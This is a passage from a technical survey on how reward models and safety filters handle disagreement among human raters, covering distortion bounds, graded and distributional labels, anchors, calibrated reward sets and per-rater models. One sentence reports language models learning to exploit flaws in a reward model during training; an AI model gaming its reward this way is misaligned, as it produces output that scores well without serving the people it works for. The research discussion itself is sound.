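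If every type of rater votes on every pair, exact training becomes possible, but it can require discarding almost all the data. Suppose panels of five mirror the 60-40 population, with three members who prefer X by 2 and two who prefer Y by 4. All five choose X in about 0.02% of panels and Y in about 0.16%. The log of the ratio of the first chance to the second is −2, exactly five times the average preference for X of −0.4, so the unanimous panels correctly favor Y, but only about one panel in 540 is unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct method guaranteed to find the best system on average must discard every vote on which the types disagree.

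In a test with three simulated types of rater who preferred different response lengths, this method raised a language model's agreement with the average preference from 67.4% to 71.7%. The researchers redrew the simulated votes for each pair until all three types agreed, so the test doesn't reflect the cost of collecting such data. They suggest that training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores would be more practical. This uses all the labels, but the developer has to know the types and have enough labels from each.

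Another option is to ask each rater about the same pair several times. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that the number of repeats needed grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by the smallest gap in average value. One of their methods turns w wins out of d repeats into an estimate of the rater's preference:

estimate = (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/w) − (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(d − w))

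A sum with no terms counts as zero, so with one vote per rater the estimate is 1 or −1 and the method just counts votes. In the 60-40 example, the average estimate starts to favor Y only at 12 repeats per rater. A randomized version needs a small, fixed number of repeats on average, though some raters have to give many more.

The proof assumes that each repeat is an independent random draw, but a person who sees the same pair 12 times will remember earlier answers. Existing data also has far too few votes per person. Aiyer and Shao note that Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each.

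These methods infer the strength of a preference from how consistently a rater chooses, but a rater may always choose the answer without a spelling mistake and still hardly care about spelling. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, propose also using decision speed, since people tend to decide faster when one option is much better. They prove that choices and response times together can recover the average preference, even from one anonymous vote per person. The proof assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding, so using the method could mean mistaking a cautious rater for an indifferent one. Their real-world test used choices between rewards received at different times, which take far less reading than two chatbot answers.

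### How large the loss can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate the worst-case distortion of alignment methods. Distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value a method achieves, so 1 is optimal and 2 means the method achieves half the best average. In their model, each rater's values lie between 0 and 1, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a rater prefers one response to another, based on the difference in value multiplied by a sharpness s. The higher s is, the more reliably raters choose the response they value more.

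With one vote per rater, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

For a pooled reward without a penalty for moving away from the starting system, distortion is at most the square of this number.

| Sharpness s | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for a pooled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
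| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The lower limit comes from populations whose votes contain no information about which response is best. With s = 5, suppose about 20% of raters value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The votes on every pair of responses then split 50-50, so they can't identify the special response, even though its average value is about 2.5 times that of any other.

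The penalty can make the worst-case distortion of pooled rewards grow exponentially with s. Suppose most raters like response C best and A a little, a tiny minority likes only B, and nearly all comparisons are between C and either A or B. Most raters almost always choose C, so the minority's votes can raise B's win rate above A's. If the penalty stops the system from giving C, the system will give B, which almost no rater wants. Gölz and colleagues leave open how much it would help to sample the compared responses from the starting system.

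Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative method, looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in a vote. It achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion, with or without the penalty, but it doesn't always give a better result. In the 60-40 example, it also chooses X, because X wins the vote. If each group's less-preferred answer is worth 0 and the largest difference is rescaled to 1, X has an average value of 0.3 and Y has 0.4. Both methods then have a distortion of 0.4/0.3, or about 1.33, well below Nash learning's worst-case distortion of 2.07 at this sharpness.

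These ratios show what could go wrong but give little information about typical losses. They also depend on the zero point of each rater's scale, which can't be inferred from votes.

### Richer representations and circular votes

A reward model converts each response into a list of features and scores those features. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that the model's excess loss, meaning its loss beyond that of a perfect prediction of the vote shares, is exactly the sum of two terms. The first, embedding loss, arises when the features make different responses look the same. The second, agreement cost, arises when no single set of scores can match the votes, even as seen through the features.

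Their example has three responses, where the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with two-thirds of the votes. Each win requires a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. The gaps around a cycle must add up to zero, but these add up to 2.08, so no scores fit all three results. If the first and third responses have identical features, the cycle can't be detected from the features, but the model wrongly predicts a 50-50 split between those two.

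Dong and colleagues conclude that a richer representation reduces embedding loss but can raise agreement cost, so an intermediate one may be best. In their tests on simulated votes, joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot comparisons, total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

With unlimited data and perfect, unrestricted fitting, adding features can't raise a reward model's lowest possible total loss, because the model can leave them unused. So the split into embedding loss and agreement cost, though useful, doesn't show that richer features make the best possible reward worse. In the three-response example, the lowest excess loss is about 0.057 per pair with either set of features. It is all embedding loss with the coarse features and all agreement cost with the fine ones. If features of intermediate richness worked best, the reason would have to be something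 else, such as limited data or imperfect training.

Low loss doesn't guarantee a good ranking, either. In the 60-40 example, one reward matches the 53.6% exactly, so embedding loss and agreement cost are both zero, yet it gives the higher score to the answer with the lower average value.

### Different values and different thresholds

The theorems about hidden differences cover any unrecorded reason for raters to vote differently, so they apply equally to raters who want different things and to raters who agree about everything except where "harmful" begins. Whether average value is a sensible target depends on which kind of disagreement the developer has.

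If raters agree on how severe every request is, pooling their comparisons does no damage, because only yes-or-no labels depend on thresholds. Suppose a request has a severity of 0, and 60% of raters have a threshold of −2 while 40% have a threshold of 4. By the earlier arithmetic, 53.6% of the labels are "harmful", although the request's severity is 0.4 below the average threshold.

Here, both groups label more severe requests "harmful" more often (59% at a severity of 1). Pooled votes therefore rank requests correctly by severity, even when the votes are anonymous, provided raters get a similar mix of requests. But the average threshold isn't necessarily the right cut-off. If the lenient raters moved their threshold from 4 to 8, the average would rise by 1.6, but a wrong decision would do no more harm than before. The developer still has to choose a cut-off, and should do so by weighing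 the harm of answering against the harm of refusing.

Numerical scores are more easily distorted. *PEBS* (2026) points out that raters use a 0–100 scale differently, and that pooling their scores mixes up these habits with real differences in quality. Two raters with the same values can appear to disagree about which of two responses is better if each rater scores only one response.

Average value makes more sense when raters want different things and have something at stake, as the low-income students do. Aouad and colleagues justify it with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives a sum of individual utilities from conditions on rational choice. But adding utilities requires a common unit, which votes don't provide. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule meets a short list of reasonable conditions, and Echenique and colleagues explain that comparing the strength of different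 people's preferences allows an average to escape this result. Such comparisons are harder with paid raters, who usually don't have to live with the answers, so a contractor's strong dislike of bullet points is not comparable to a student's need for tuition money.

The two cases can overlap. A rater may have a low threshold for "harmful" because they care more about potential victims. If raters then choose between answering a request and refusing it, their different thresholds reflect different values, and it is reasonable to ask what each choice is worth on average. The labels would look the same in either case, so a developer would have to ask raters what they think is at stake.

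### The case for one compromise

Shirali and colleagues give two reasons why a developer often needs a single default. The system may not know which type of user it is serving, and a shared standard of truth or safety may matter more than individual taste. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues also accept that raters may share a standard for safety, but they doubt that raters share one for tasks where cultures and beliefs differ.

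Any default gives up some value, however the developer chooses it. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) considers two equally common types of user, each of which values a different one of two responses and places no value on the other. Any mix of the two responses that is the same for everyone has an average value of 0.5, while giving each type its favorite has a value of 1. Better vote counting can't recover that difference. When the system has access to users' group memberships, the paper's method gives every group the worst-case guarantee that Gölz and colleagues found for the whole population, even if the groups overlap. In an experiment based on people's ratings of four coffees, the method reduced the average distortion for the worst-off group from 1.28 under Nash learning to 1.08.

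Pooling also limits the influence of a few people with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues say catering to such preferences could be dangerous. If 99% of raters prefer X by 2 units and 1% prefer Y by 200, Y has a slightly higher average value, but a pooled reward scores X clearly higher. This is good if the 1% are fanatics and bad if they are the only people who need the answer, but the votes are the same in both cases.

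## Training experiments with graded and distributional labels

When Meta collected preference labels for its Llama 3 models, raters could mark the better answer as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". Meta then treated the top two grades as equal and discarded the pairs with the other two. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) cites this as a waste of information that raters had spent extra time providing. Split votes contain similar information. Researchers have tried to use both kinds of information through finer labels and through reward models that predict more than one number. The methods below don't require a developer to know which rater gave which label.

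### Labels between "better" and "worse"

Liu and colleagues turn each grade into a number from 0 to 1 and use it as a soft label. With five grades, "better" becomes 1, "slightly better" 0.75, a tie 0.5, "slightly worse" 0.25 and "worse" 0. The loss is then lowest when the score gap is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, for a "slightly better" pair and zero for a tie.

The method assumes that the average label equals the share of people who prefer the first answer. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first answer, and raters can only say "better" (1), "tie" (0.5) or "worse" (0). The assumption holds if, for example, 60% say "better" and 40% say "tie" (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8). To help it hold, Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer.

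This asks raters to judge how many others would agree with them, which the participants in Marti and colleagues' study did poorly. Raters are also likely to use "slightly better" when their own preference is weak. Suppose 60% of raters find X slightly better than Y, and 40% find Y much better. The average label for X is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.45, so the reward is higher for Y, although X would win a vote 60 to 40. That breaks the assumption that grades stand for shares of people, but it may be the better result, because the grades include strength of preference, which votes leave out. A developer has to decide whether the grades stand for shares of people or for strength of preference, since one number can't represent both.

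If the assumption holds, finer labels help when data is limited, because they reduce noise. They make no difference with unlimited data, because the expected loss is the same. When 75% of people prefer A, two-way labels are 1 in 75% of cases and 0 in the rest, with a variance of 0.19. If raters can also call a tie, the labels can be half 1 and half 0.5, with a variance of 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove that graded labels never have a higher Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a model can fit pure noise, than two-way labels. Lower complexity gives a stronger guarantee that what the model learned will carry over to new data.

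They tested this by training two small reward models on labels of different granularity. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model picks the better of two answers.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two values | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three values | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five values | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

On new pairs from the training dataset, the labels hardly mattered, and every version scored between 93.3% and 94.0%.

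These graded labels came from a much larger reward model, not from people. The researchers drew them from the probability that the model gave for each pair. Finer labels therefore let the small models copy the large one more closely, and the large one led the RewardBench rankings at the time. The two-value labels were also single random draws, as if one rater had judged each pair, so the experiment has no majority-vote baseline. It shows that less noisy labels help, but it doesn't show that a human rater's "slightly better" is less noisy.

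A second experiment replaced some of the 32,768 training pairs with ties. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, Gemma's RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 84.9%, and Llama's barely changed. The ties affected confidence much more. Without them, Gemma picked the right answer for 94% of new pairs from the training dataset, but its average loss was 6.5, far worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 50%. With a quarter ties, the loss fell to 0.60. Developers who drop tied pairs, as NVIDIA does, may be discarding examples that would keep a reward model from becoming overconfident.

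### A probability for each rating

A reward model that gives each response one score can represent disagreement only by narrowing the gap between two scores. It gives two answers the same score whether raters find them equally good or half the raters love the first and hate the second while the other half feel the opposite. A distributional reward can, in principle, distinguish these cases.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts a probability for every rating on a scale. The chance that A beats B is the sum, over every rating s, of

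P(A gets s) × P(B gets less than s)

Suppose answer B is certain to get a 5, while answer A is equally likely to get a 1 or a 9. A then beats B half the time. An ordinary reward model would give both answers the same score, but here the ratings show that people disagree about A.

However, training on winners and losers doesn't push the model toward such a prediction. The paper shows that the loss falls as the model moves the winner's probability toward the top of the scale and the loser's toward the bottom. An answer that won narrowly gets the same push as one that won unanimously. The researchers therefore add labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" to some answers and train the model to put most of its probability in the matching part of the scale.

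The version with 32 billion parameters averaged 68.5% accuracy on three benchmarks, and 68.9% with the quality labels. A Bradley-Terry model with 27 billion parameters averaged 64.3%, although it did better on the one benchmark made up of human preferences (68.3%, against 63.9% and 64.6% for the 32-billion-parameter version). The models were built on different language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting a distribution. The accuracy scores also don't measure whether the predicted spread matches the disagreement among raters.

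### Why votes cannot fix the spread

A simpler distributional reward predicts two numbers for each response, a mean score and a spread (the standard deviation). If scores follow a normal distribution, then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((mean A − mean B) / √(spread A² + spread B²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The square root is the combined spread. If the means differ by 1 and the combined spread is 2, the result is Φ(0.5), or 69%. If the means differ by 0.5 and the combined spread is 1, it is again 69%. The first pair has a larger difference in quality and more disagreement, but no number of votes will distinguish it from the second.

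Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that multiplying every mean and every spread by the same number leaves all predicted votes unchanged. In most preference datasets, raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt could even have its own multiplier. A larger spread on a medical question than on a poem therefore wouldn't show that people disagree more about the medical answers.

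Their solution is to add two anchors, a low bar and a high bar at fixed points on the scale, and to record whether each response clears them. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1:

| Response | Chance of clearing the low bar | Chance of clearing the high bar | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 16% | 0 | 1 |
| B | 69% | 31% | 0 | 2 |

For A, the low bar lies one standard deviation below the mean and the high bar one above it. The bars are 2 units apart, so the standard deviation is 1. For B, the bars lie only half a standard deviation from the mean, so the standard deviation is 2. In general, with z₁ and z₂ as the values at which Φ equals the two chances,

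spread = (high bar − low bar) / (z₁ − z₂)

mean = low bar + spread × z₁

Two known probabilities are therefore enough to find two unknowns. With real data, the probabilities are estimates, and the smaller of the two datasets (preferences or anchors) limits the accuracy of the results.

### Results with anchors

Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets with divided votes. These are the accuracies for a model with 3 billion parameters on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences:

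| Method | MultiPref, RewardBench | MultiPref, PPE-P | HelpSteer3, RewardBench | HelpSteer3, PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Mean and spread, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and spread, with anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Soft labels beat majority labels in three of the four columns, but by at most 2.2 points, and lost by 4.2 points in the fourth. Predicting a spread without anchors did not consistently improve results. Anchors gave the best result in three columns, with gains of 4 points or more on RewardBench. The anchored model kept most of its advantage with half of the anchor labels.

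Much of the gain probably comes from the source of the anchor labels. For the results in the table, a strong language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored the responses, and the researchers set the bars at fixed points in the distribution of its scores. The anchored model therefore learned from an AI judge, while the other three learned only from the preference data. A fairer baseline would be an ordinary reward model trained with the same judge's labels.

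The source of the anchors also affects what the spread means. Each response got one score from the judge, so the anchor labels contain no human disagreement. The reward model learns from them how predictable the judge's verdict is. Fang and colleagues show that anchors make the means and spreads less correlated, which suggests that the two numbers carry different information. Evidence that the spreads predict which answers people disagree about would be more convincing.

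A developer could ask people for the anchor labels. But unlike comparisons, these labels depend on what each rater considers "good enough", so the estimated spread would include differences between raters' thresholds.

The training tests support soft labels more strongly than the accuracy figures do. The researchers used each reward model to train a small language model, then scored the results with a separate, larger reward model. Scores soon fell with both the majority-label model and the unanchored spread model, as the language model learned to exploit flaws in the reward. Soft labels without anchors avoided this rapid decline, and the anchored models did well throughout.

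When the researchers instead used the anchored reward to pick the best of several answers, they got better results by subtracting some of the spread from the mean. In the example with two bars, subtracting the full spread gives A a score of −1 and B −2, so the system picks A. This rule makes sense if a large spread means the reward model is unsure, but if it means that people disagree, the rule penalizes answers that a minority needs, as pooled rewards already tend to do.

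### Several reward functions in place of one

Halpern and colleagues represent disagreement with a weighted set of complete reward functions. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the weighted share of functions that score A above B equals the share of raters who prefer A. If 60% of raters prefer A, functions with 60% of the weight should score A higher. The error is the squared difference between the two shares, averaged over pairs.

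The set of reward functions can be fairly small. As with the sample size in an opinion poll, the number of functions needed does not grow with the population. It is proportional to 1/ε for an average squared error of ε. If k raters are chosen at random and each one's preferences are used as a reward function, the expected squared error for a pair is p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of the population that prefers A. This is at most 1/(4k), and some choice of k raters must do at least as well as the average choice. So 25 functions can bring the typical error down to 10 percentage points, and 100 can bring it down to 5.

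The theorem shows that such a set exists, but not how to find it. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for a single prompt with known vote shares, so there is probably no efficient general method. As a shortcut, they add one reward model at a time, train it on the remaining errors, and then readjust all the weights.

Another theorem limits the total weight of outliers, meaning functions that disagree with raters at least twice as often as the best one does, but it guarantees very little on divided data. The average majority in MultiPref is 63%, so any reward function disagrees with a random rater at least 37% of the time. With that minimum, the theorem's limit on the outliers' total weight never falls below about 59%.

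The researchers used four datasets to build sets of up to eight reward models from Llama 3 8B. They compared each set with the best possible single reward, which always picks the majority's answer. Sets of two to four models had lower error on new prompts, and the gains tapered off at around six. The models in a set also ranked answers quite differently.

The baseline, a reward that always sides with the majority, is easy to beat when raters are closely divided. On a 60–40 pair, it predicts 100%, for an error of 0.16. Two opposite reward functions with equal weight predict 50% for every pair, for an error of 0.01 on this one. Averaged over a dataset, this uninformative set beats the perfect majority reward whenever the average majority is below 75%, as it is in MultiPref (63%) and, narrowly, HelpSteer2 (74%). The average majority is higher in PersonalLLM (76%), where AI models supplied the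 ratings, and in a set of Reddit summaries (84%) with about seven or eight human raters per pair. The result on the Reddit summaries is therefore the best evidence that the method learned something about how people disagree.

The baseline also counts only which answer a reward function prefers. A single reward trained on soft labels can predict a 60% vote directly, so the experiments don't show that a set predicts votes better than soft labels do. A set has an advantage later, when a developer trains a separate system on each function, because those systems can produce several kinds of answer. A system trained on a single reward tends to produce one kind, even if the reward predicts the vote accurately.

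Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use these systems: show the user several answers or a summary of them, choose the system that fits the user's stated preferences, or pick one at random with probability proportional to its weight. Random choice suits story writing but would be reckless where safety is at stake. If functions with 10% of the weight favored giving bomb-making instructions, one in ten requests for them would succeed. The researchers say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on sensitive issues.

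Without rater IDs, the functions also may not match anyone's views. As with the lock-picking request and the cruel joke, evenly split votes on two topics could come from one function that is strict on both and one that is lenient on both, or from two functions that are each strict on a different topic.

### Five ways to merge the same ratings

The most direct comparison of ways to handle disagreement comes from *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI responses to prompts about gender. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and raters disagreed on about 85% of the responses. The researchers merged the five-point toxicity ratings in different ways and used each version to fine-tune seven models with 1 to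 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, kept separate | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| Most common rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasize that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. But some of the differences in the table may come from the amount of training data. Keeping every rating gives about 5,500 labels, a majority vote gives at most 1,761, and requiring unanimity leaves only around 260.

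Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting, because both give one label per response. Averaging reduced toxicity 45% more than majority voting did, and almost as much as keeping every rating did. Since an average also hides disagreement, its advantage over majority voting probably comes from using the order of the scale. If three people answer "disagree", "neutral" and "strongly agree", no rating is the most common and the majority rule picks one at random, while the average is closest to "neutral". With three raters and five options, this must happen often. The study is good evidence for averaging graded ratings instead of voting on them, but much weaker evidence for keeping disagreement.

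Finer scales also helped, with a reduction of 0.242 for five points, 0.225 for three and 0.198 for two. Ali and colleagues made the shorter scales by merging the five-point answers, and the two-point version dropped neutral ratings, so it had less data. People who see only two options might also answer differently.

These figures measure how much toxicity fell, not how well the models reflect raters' views. The models' makers had altered them or trained them to refuse less, which left a lot of toxicity to remove. GPT-4o-mini agreed with two experts about 85% of the time, but the check covered only 50 responses.

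### Predicting how people will divide

Paying several people to rate each item is expensive, so developers might want a language model to predict how raters would split instead. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on hate speech, emotions in online posts and preferences between chatbot answers. They compared ordinary chat models with DeepSeek-R1 and related models, whose developers had trained them to reason by rewarding answers that software can check, such as correct solutions to math problems. The models ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

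On items where the minority was between a third and half of the raters, the reasoning models predicted the split better than the ordinary models in only 18% of matched comparisons. On randomly chosen items the results were mixed. Making the reasoning models think for longer rarely helped. But asking the ordinary models to reason step by step improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons on the divided items, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which the two kinds of model gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the labeling guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model considered people's different backgrounds.

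None of the models predicted the split between raters very well. On the divided items, always answering "50%" would be off by at most 17 percentage points, while the average errors for each kind of model and dataset were between 19 and 29 points. These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do better, but increasing model size improved predictions of the majority's answer more than predictions of the split.

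Ni and colleagues also trained two small models on thousands of human label distributions. These predicted which hate speech and emotion items people would disagree about better than the language models did. On chatbot preferences, their predictions had almost no correlation with actual disagreement (0.02 or less). One was still off by only 9 points on the divided pairs, probably because it predicted close to 50% every time. The reward models in *Diverging Preferences* similarly became less confident about everything when trained on every rater's label.

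How a developer asks for the prediction matters a lot. Asking a model what percentage of people would say "yes" almost always worked better than asking it ten times for the most likely answer and counting the results. A model used as a judge may answer "harmful" ten times out of ten even when people disagree.

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters to match the distribution of people's answers to 1,506 survey questions about politics and society, using the same loss as for soft labels. On new questions, the distance between the predicted and actual distributions fell from 0.22 to 0.13. This distance measures how many answers would have to move, and how far along the scale, for the two distributions to match. Making the original model less confident by the same amount on every question reduced the distance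 to 0.17, so more than half of the gain could have come from lower confidence alone. The remaining improvement shows that the model also learned something about how people answer particular questions. Training on one topic also improved predictions on almost all the others.

As a side effect, the training lowered the model's accuracy on a general-knowledge test in nearly every subject Jo plotted. A second model, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, improved on that test but cut off about a third of its short stories and told jokes without punchlines. Jo calls such changes unpredictable. The stories and jokes may have suffered because this model had learned to stop after a few words. Training another copy on only the most popular answers would show whether matching the distribution of answers also contributed.

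### From a share of raters to a decision

An obvious objection to all these methods is that a safety filter has to allow or refuse a request in the end, so a distribution only postpones the choice. But the best choice depends on the probability of harm and on the cost of each mistake. If wrongly allowing a request costs nine times as much as wrongly refusing one, and p is the chance that answering would cause harm, the expected costs are

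allow: 9 × p

refuse: 1 × (1 − p)

Refusing a request has a lower expected loss than allowing it when p, the probability that the request is harmful, is above 0.1. At p = 0.3, the expected loss is 2.7 for allowing and 0.7 for refusing. But if 30% of raters labeled such a request harmful, a filter trained on majority labels would learn to treat it as safe.

A distribution is even more useful when the developer has a third option, such as asking the user for more context or sending the request to a person. If that option has a loss of 0.3, it has the lowest expected loss for any p between about 0.03 and 0.7. Training on majority labels pushes a filter's predictions toward 0 and 1, so the filter would seldom use the third option on the requests that need it.

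It would be a mistake, however, to plug the share of raters who say "harmful" straight into this formula. A 10% share can go with very different chances of harm:

- If raters press the wrong button 10% of the time, a harmless request gets 10% "harmful" votes, and the filter would be on the verge of refusing everything.
- If one rater in ten is a pharmacist who recognizes a dangerous combination of medicines, the chance of harm may be close to 100%.
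- If raters agree about the risk and one in ten has a very low threshold for "harmful", the vote reflects that threshold and adds nothing to what they all believe about the risk.
- If one rater in ten objects to a cruel joke on principle, there may be no hidden fact for a probability to describe. The developer has to decide how much weight the objection deserves.

A model's confidence is a third quantity. Ni and colleagues give the example of an item that 60% of people label one way and 40% the other. A model that is 100% confident in the majority label is right about the majority, but we can't tell from its confidence that 40% of people chose the other label.

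For factual risks, a developer can convert the share of raters who vote "harmful" into a probability of harm by having experts investigate a sample of requests. Suppose the experts find that 2% of requests with a 10% "harmful" vote would have led to real harm, as would 10% of requests with a 30% vote. A filter meant to refuse requests with more than a 10% chance of harm should then refuse above a 30% vote rather than a 10% vote. The developer would also need far more labels than usual. If 10% of people consider a request harmful, a panel of five raters has a 59% chance of including none of them.

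## Models of individual raters and groups

Soft labels and distributional rewards record how many raters disagree, but not which ones. A developer who stores a rater ID with every label can predict how each rater would judge a new item. The developer can then choose which raters' predicted judgments to follow, or adapt the system to each user's answers.

### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed an early method of this kind. They used the toxicity ratings that Kumar and colleagues had collected, in which each person scored at least 20 comments from 0 to 4. The method has four steps:

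1. Train a model to predict how each rater in the dataset would score any comment. It combines the comment's text with learned numbers for the rater and for the rater's demographic groups, much as a film service predicts what a subscriber will like.
2. The developer fills 12 jury seats by description, for example with six women and six men.
3. For each new comment, the software draws raters who fit the descriptions, predicts their scores and averages them.
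4. It repeats the draw 100 times and takes the median of the averages. A result of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more counts as toxic.

Sixteen moderators of online communities chose the makeup of juries of raters. On average, the juries' share of non-White raters was 2.9 times the dataset's. The juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments. Two random raters disagreed 46% of the time on these comments, compared with 37% on the rest.

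Some verdicts may have changed because the models differed, not because of the choice of jurors. The jury model predicted the average score of ten actual raters with an error of 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier, so the two would disagree on some comments even with the same jury. Using the same model to compare each moderator's jury with one that mirrored the dataset would isolate the effect of choosing jurors.

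Knowing who the rater is clearly helps to predict individual scores. The average error was 0.90 for the standard classifier and 0.61 for the jury model. But some of that gain probably comes from learning how strict each rater is. Gordon and colleagues note that Kumar's team had already made much better predictions by adding or subtracting one fixed number for each rater. That adjustment can capture differences in raters' thresholds but not in their criteria.

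### A few weights per person

Low-rank reward models are designed to capture criterion differences. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, give all raters the same K reward functions and each rater a short list of weights:

r = w1·v1 + w2·v2 + ... + wK·vK

Here v1 to vK are the scores that the shared functions give an answer. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Training fits the functions and all the raters' weights together, using the usual Bradley-Terry loss. For a new rater, the developer keeps the functions fixed and fits only that rater's weights.

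The learned functions have no names, but suppose one measures caution and the other completeness. The two painkiller answers might then score as follows:

| Answer | Caution | Completeness | Reward for rater 1 (weights 0.8 and 0.2) | Reward for rater 2 (weights 0.2 and 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: doses and warnings | 1 | 5 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| B: ask a pharmacist | 4 | 1 | 3.4 | 1.6 |

Rater 1 chooses B 83% of the time, and rater 2 chooses A 93% of the time, even though they agree about how cautious and how complete each answer is.

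A rater would be indifferent between these answers at a caution weight of 4/7, or about 0.57, so choosing B suggests a higher weight and choosing A suggests a lower one. Other pairs have different thresholds. With two functions, only one weight is unknown, and ten comparisons like this one would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.09 at best. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to fit a new person's weights.

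Freedman also lets weights be negative, so one function can represent something that some people like and others dislike. The personal reward models vote as a jury on several candidate answers. In tests with simulated raters given moral profiles from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, changing either the makeup of the jury or the voting rule could change the winner. A developer who has to give everyone the same answer therefore still has to decide how to combine the individual models.

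### Prototypes and inferred types

In *PAL*, Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) represent each rater by an ideal point in a space of answers and assume that the rater prefers the answer closer to that point. Each ideal point is a weighted mix of a few shared prototypes. The model resembles prototype models of categorization, but it uses distance to predict which answer people prefer rather than which category they choose.

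*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that adapts to each new person without fitting new weights. A network takes two to eight of the person's labeled comparisons and outputs a range of plausible positions in a space of rater types. The reward model then scores answers for a rater at one of those positions. A wider range means more uncertainty about the person's position, so the developer can choose questions that would narrow the range. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way gave the same performance with half as many questions.

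Both methods predicted choices much better than a pooled reward when researchers created the disagreement themselves. Chen and colleagues added color filters to images and simulated groups that liked different colors. Their model predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a pooled reward. Poddar and colleagues simulated two users, one who valued helpfulness and one who valued honesty. Their model predicted 75% of choices, compared with 50% for a pooled reward. But they had removed the pairs on which the two users agreed, so no single reward could match both users' choices on any remaining pair.

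Real raters are harder to predict. On a set of Reddit summaries, Chen and colleagues' accuracy barely changed, from 59.3% with one prototype to 59.7% with five. They blame strict instructions and the practice of keeping only raters who agreed with the researchers. Bose and colleagues, however, found larger gains on data from the same source. The table shows their results for people whose labels they hadn't used to learn the shared functions:

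| Data | Comparisons per new person | Pooled | Variational | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 60.0% | 62.1% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| Simulated, very diverse | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |

Testing on the simulated users gives LoRe an advantage because each one is a weighted mix of ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. On the Reddit data, LoRe's lead over the pooled reward shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4 when the researchers used 150 comparisons per training rater instead of 100.

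The PRISM result is the most impressive and the hardest to explain. LoRe gained ten points with only four choices between two answers from each person. Those choices can come out in only 16 ways, so they give very little information about a person. Giving each person someone else's weights would show how much of the gain comes from personalization. If accuracy stayed near 71%, the gain would come from LoRe learning a better general reward.

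### What comparisons leave out

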